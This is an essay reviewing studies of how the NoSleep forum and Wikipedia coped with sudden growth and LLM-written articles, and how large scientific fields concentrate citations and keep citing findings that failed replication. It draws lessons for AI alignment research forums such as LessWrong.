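NoSleep, one of the ten communities in the Reddit study, publishes horror stories, and readers must comment as if every story were true, so even calling a post a "nice story" breaks the rules. NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers when it joined the default list in May 2014 and over 2 million a year later. Far fewer people took an active part, and after an initial jump, the number commenting each month grew by only about 8% in the following year, according to Lin and colleagues.

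For *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill interviewed 12 NoSleep members, including four moderators, about how the forum coped with its sudden growth. The moderators had recruited help before the surge, according to Community Data Science's summary of the study, and they agreed on decisions in a private forum to enforce the rules consistently. Software caught simple violations, and each writer could submit only one story every 24 hours. A reminder of the rules appeared in the comment box, and people who broke a rule by mistake could correct their text and resubmit it.

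Ordinary readers did much of the remaining moderation by reporting comments that broke the rules or voting them down until Reddit hid them, so the moderators didn't have to deal with every case quickly. This worked because the readers largely agreed about what belonged on NoSleep and what made a good story.

The strictness annoyed some experienced writers. After the influx, the moderators banned stories about demons and vampires to keep the fiction believable, but these writers thought they could make such stories work. One of them began contributing less. The interviews may make the outcome look too good, because only one of the 12 people interviewed described himself as a former member.

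### LLM text on Wikipedia

These studies mostly predate LLMs, which have made it harder for Wikipedia's editors to judge newcomers. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a panel where Sage Ross, an experienced editor, explained that editors used to trust people whose writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. LLMs can now produce writing with both qualities. The English Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

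Newcomers may be the least able to catch a model's mistakes. In an interview for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an editor with 20 years' experience said he could accept or reject a model's suggestions, but a new user would "just accept, accept, accept".

The most common failure is a citation that doesn't support the claim. An article about a beetle cited real German and French sources that were off-topic, and the French one was about a different organism. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that volunteers who clean up such articles now compare claims with their sources. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough to justify deleting a page without discussion.

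Wiki Education, which helps university students edit Wikipedia, ran years of old student work through the AI detector Pangram and got no hits from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This suggests that Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated, although students' encyclopedia entries are quite different from technical forum posts. LessWrong could run the same kind of check on its own archive.

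### What a research forum could copy

NoSleep's moderators knew in advance when new users would arrive. Alignment forums often can too, because training programmes know when their cohorts will finish. A forum could recruit temporary reviewers for those weeks, but they would be harder to find than NoSleep's moderators were, because a reviewer has to recognise a bad experiment, whereas a new moderator mainly had to learn the rules.

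Clear norms work best when newcomers can follow them immediately. Before authors submit a post, a forum's text editor could display reminders to link their code, cite the closest earlier work and compare their method with a simple baseline. These reminders would take no reviewer time and would catch some misunderstandings before anyone had to reject a post, but they wouldn't help a beginner judge whether the question was worth asking.

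If a forum rejects posts automatically, Wikipedia's experience is a good reason to have a person answer authors who ask why, though this needn't involve several rounds of coaching. The forum could also measure the effects of rejection by tracking accepted and rejected first-time authors and comparing how many post again and how good their later work is. Some of those who leave might have become reviewers, though the forum needn't try to keep everyone.

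Voting is harder to copy. NoSleep's readers can tell whether a comment breaks the illusion, and a story they enjoy has largely succeeded, but a research post can be popular and still be wrong.

Research also takes much longer to judge than a Wikipedia edit. On Wikipedia, a bot removes crude vandalism within seconds. Of the newcomer edits that other editors undid within 48 hours, half were undone in under two hours, according to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* Researchers needed new experiments, and in some cases years, to find the problems with sparse autoencoders. A forum could therefore pass every test in the Reddit study, with steady votes, few complaints and its usual topics, while readers upvoted false results. Withdrawing a post also doesn't remove its conclusions from papers that have already relied on it, whereas Wikipedia's editors can restore an earlier version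 of an article with one click.

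## Citation in large scientific fields

When a field grows, people with too much to read may keep citing the papers they already know, and a weak finding may still be cited after someone has refuted it. Two studies from 2021 looked for these problems in other sciences. One found that citations are more concentrated in larger fields, but couldn't show that size was the cause. The other found that papers that failed a replication had more citations than papers that passed, although larger samples from psychology show no such gap.

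### Small and large fields compared

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations. The data came from the Web of Science, an index that sorts papers into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans treated each subject as a field and measured its size by the number of papers published each year.

Electrical and electronic engineering grew tenfold, and its most-cited papers took a growing share of citations:

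| Papers a year | Share going to the top 0.1% of papers | Share going to the top 1% | Share going to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Other measures, estimated across all fields, also differed with size:

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
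| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a paper from 1980 to enter the top 0.1%, if it ever did | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that count as disruptive | 49% | 13% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking of the top 50 didn't change. A paper counts as disruptive if most later papers that cite it don't also cite its references, which suggests that it replaced earlier work instead of adding to it.

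In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. A new paper was also less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%. The few that did got there almost immediately, so readers probably hadn't found them gradually through other papers' references. This is bad for beginners, because few people are waiting for their papers, which may depend on being found gradually through references.

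### Why readers might fall back on famous papers

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is overload. Readers and reviewers who face too many papers stop judging each one on its merits and instead classify it by its relation to a paper they already know. An idea that doesn't resemble familiar work is then less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper, which adds to that paper's citations.

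The second mechanism is competition among new ideas. A new idea may need time to spread through a field before the next one distracts people. Similarly, a grain that lands on a settled sandpile can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if grains fall too fast, many small avalanches interrupt each other.

Citation data can't show what anyone read or ignored, and some of the patterns could have more mundane causes. Chance will often reverse the order of two papers that average 10 and 12 citations a year, but almost never the order of two that average 1,000 and 1,200. Larger fields produce more citations, so their rankings would be steadier even if readers behaved the same way. The disruption score has a similar weakness, because the more references a paper has, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite one of them.

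A much-cited paper also doesn't necessarily prevent new ideas. A 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and Chu and Evans accept that the field has hardly stagnated.

The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the PNAS paper's hypothesis that progress slows in large fields very plausible, but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Sparse autoencoders also spread quickly through a growing field, although their adopters were slower to run the harder checks. By the post's argument, a new theory of alignment would suffer more from crowding than a new experimental tool.

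### Size or age

Fields usually grow as they age, and researchers in an old field may keep citing the same papers because they have found good ones. Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out directly. But when they controlled for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers still raised the correlation between successive top-50 rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

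That is much less than in the simple comparison, where the correlation rises by 0.49 between 1,000 and 100,000 papers a year, or about 0.25 for each tenfold increase. Adjusting for year and subject therefore leaves only a little over a third of the association.

Chu and Evans also followed individual authors in electrical engineering, to see whether only people who joined a crowded field relied on famous papers. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. Experienced researchers seem to change their habits too, so beginners reading less widely isn't the only reason for a shift towards famous papers.

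But this estimate is fragile, because fields tend to grow over time and it's hard to separate the effects of size and date within one field. In the same analysis, the chance of citing a top-1% paper fell by about 0.3 points each year, so about seven years of decline would cancel the effect of tenfold growth.

Even if size is to blame, Chu and Evans don't think that limiting the number of papers would be enough. Authors who can publish less may choose their safest work, which would be a hidden drawback of caps like those at arXiv and ICLR. Chu and Evans would rather see leading journals give space to papers that are less conventional, and universities reward researchers for writing fewer, deeper papers.

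### Papers that failed replication

A replication tests a published claim on new data. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined three projects that had repeated experiments from leading journals. It used the 80 papers whose replication results experts had bet on in advance: 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. For half of these papers, the replication did not find a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

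*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* found that, by the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The press release misreported this as "153 times more", as the statistician Andrew Gelman noticed in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper.

The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, but only eight papers there failed to replicate and 13 replicated, so a few famous papers could account for much of it. In psychology alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The overall result held across 36 versions of the analysis, and also when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy added the psychology papers on which nobody had bet.

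They also looked at roughly 2,000 papers that cited the studies that failed to replicate after the replications came out. Only 12% mentioned the failure or any conflicting evidence. The figure was 15% for papers from *Nature* and *Science* and 9% for economics. The other 88% didn't necessarily rely on a false result, because the replication projects usually repeated one experiment from each paper, and an author may have cited the paper for something else.

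Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results. Experts who bet on which studies would replicate were good at predicting the failures, so reviewers might have had doubts too. A commenter on Gelman's post offered a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so papers that fail to replicate could be cited more even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

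Newer evidence also makes it less clear that reviewers could have known which findings would replicate. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, from a much larger replication programme that reported in 2026, found only a modest correlation (median 0.23) between predictions by people or machines and the replication results.

### Larger samples

Ruben Arslan had already looked for a gap in one of the three projects. In *Revised* (2019), a quick analysis of 99 psychology papers, he found no association between whether a study replicated and how often it was cited. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) pooled 190 studies from eight sets of replications. Eighty of the studies had replicated, and citation counts didn't predict which ones.

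There may still be a citation gap despite these results, because the label "failed" is unreliable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested claims from 164 papers and judged the results in 13 ways. Between 29% and 75% of the papers replicated, depending on the method. If researchers put some sound papers in the failed group and some unsound papers in the replicated group, a real difference in citations will look smaller than it is. In Gelman's post, the communication researcher Carol Ting made the related objection that a single statistical cutoff shouldn't decide whether a finding counts as false.

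Taken together, the studies give little reason to think that a much-cited finding is either more or less likely to be true than other findings, though a busy newcomer may well trust it more because many people have cited it.

### What happens after a failure

A failed replication ought to change people's minds a great deal. According to Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, a failure in the large psychology project cut the median estimated probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 6%. Citations fell far less:

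- Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles and estimated that failure reduced citations by 5 to 9% compared with success. The difference was not statistically significant.
- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed and estimated a 14% fall, from about 24 citations a year to 21. The effect grew with time.

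Clark and colleagues had the larger sample of failures, but they compared each paper only with its own expected citation path, so other criticism from around the same time could explain part of the decline. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), a conference talk by a researcher at Birkbeck, University of London, on a study with Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler, should help with this because it compares failed papers with similar papers as controls. The study draws on a library of over 1,000 replications, but its results are preliminary.

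Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut citations by more than half in the following years. One likely reason is that a journal marks the retracted paper itself, whereas a failed replication is a separate paper that many readers never see. In von Hippel's sample, fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

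Holzmeister and colleagues describe a new tool that adds information about replications to the reference manager Zotero, so that authors can see it while preparing their citations. A forum could more simply link to a failed replication at the top of the original post. Once somebody had done the replication, adding the link would take reviewers little time, and it would reach newcomers who hadn't heard about the problem.

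### Does any of this apply to AI alignment?

None of these studies compares beginners with established researchers, and the replicated papers mostly came from selective journals. The studies can show how a scientific community treats weak findings, but not whether novices produce more of them.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) provides bibliometric data on AI safety research, but it can't show whether citations in alignment became more concentrated after the inflow began in 2022. It covers papers from 1985 to 2019, using data retrieved in January 2020. It searched three academic databases for 11 topics, including fairness, privacy and AI ethics, so its scope is much broader than alignment. It found strong growth from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most, but it counted papers and didn't measure how concentrated their citations were.

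Juric and colleagues also warned that a lot of interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

Alignment is probably too small to resemble the fields where Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. LessWrong accepted 507 posts on all subjects in February 2026, a rate of about 6,000 a year. If the estimate for individual engineers applied to alignment researchers, tripling the number of papers would move only about one citation in 100 to the top 1% of papers. But many alignment researchers also try to follow machine learning, where a single conference now receives tens of thousands of submissions, so they could be overloaded even if their own field stayed small.

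A field whose members know each other may correct mistakes faster, because people can pass on warnings in conversation. The experts who read the early criticism of sparse autoencoders on LessWrong largely accepted it. But newcomers are the least likely to hear such warnings, and they may trust a famous paper's claims because nobody has published a formal correction. Readers can also start relying on familiar authors long before a field publishes 100,000 papers a year, and some on LessWrong may already do so.

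LessWrong could test this by counting the links between AI posts since 2018 and measuring how many go to the most-linked 1% of posts, how much the top 50 changes each year, and how long a new author's post takes to attract its first links. Most scientific fields grow over decades, but the number of AI posts jumped within a month in April 2022, so an abrupt change in linking would be hard to attribute to the field's age. It could still reflect the new audience that arrived at the same time.
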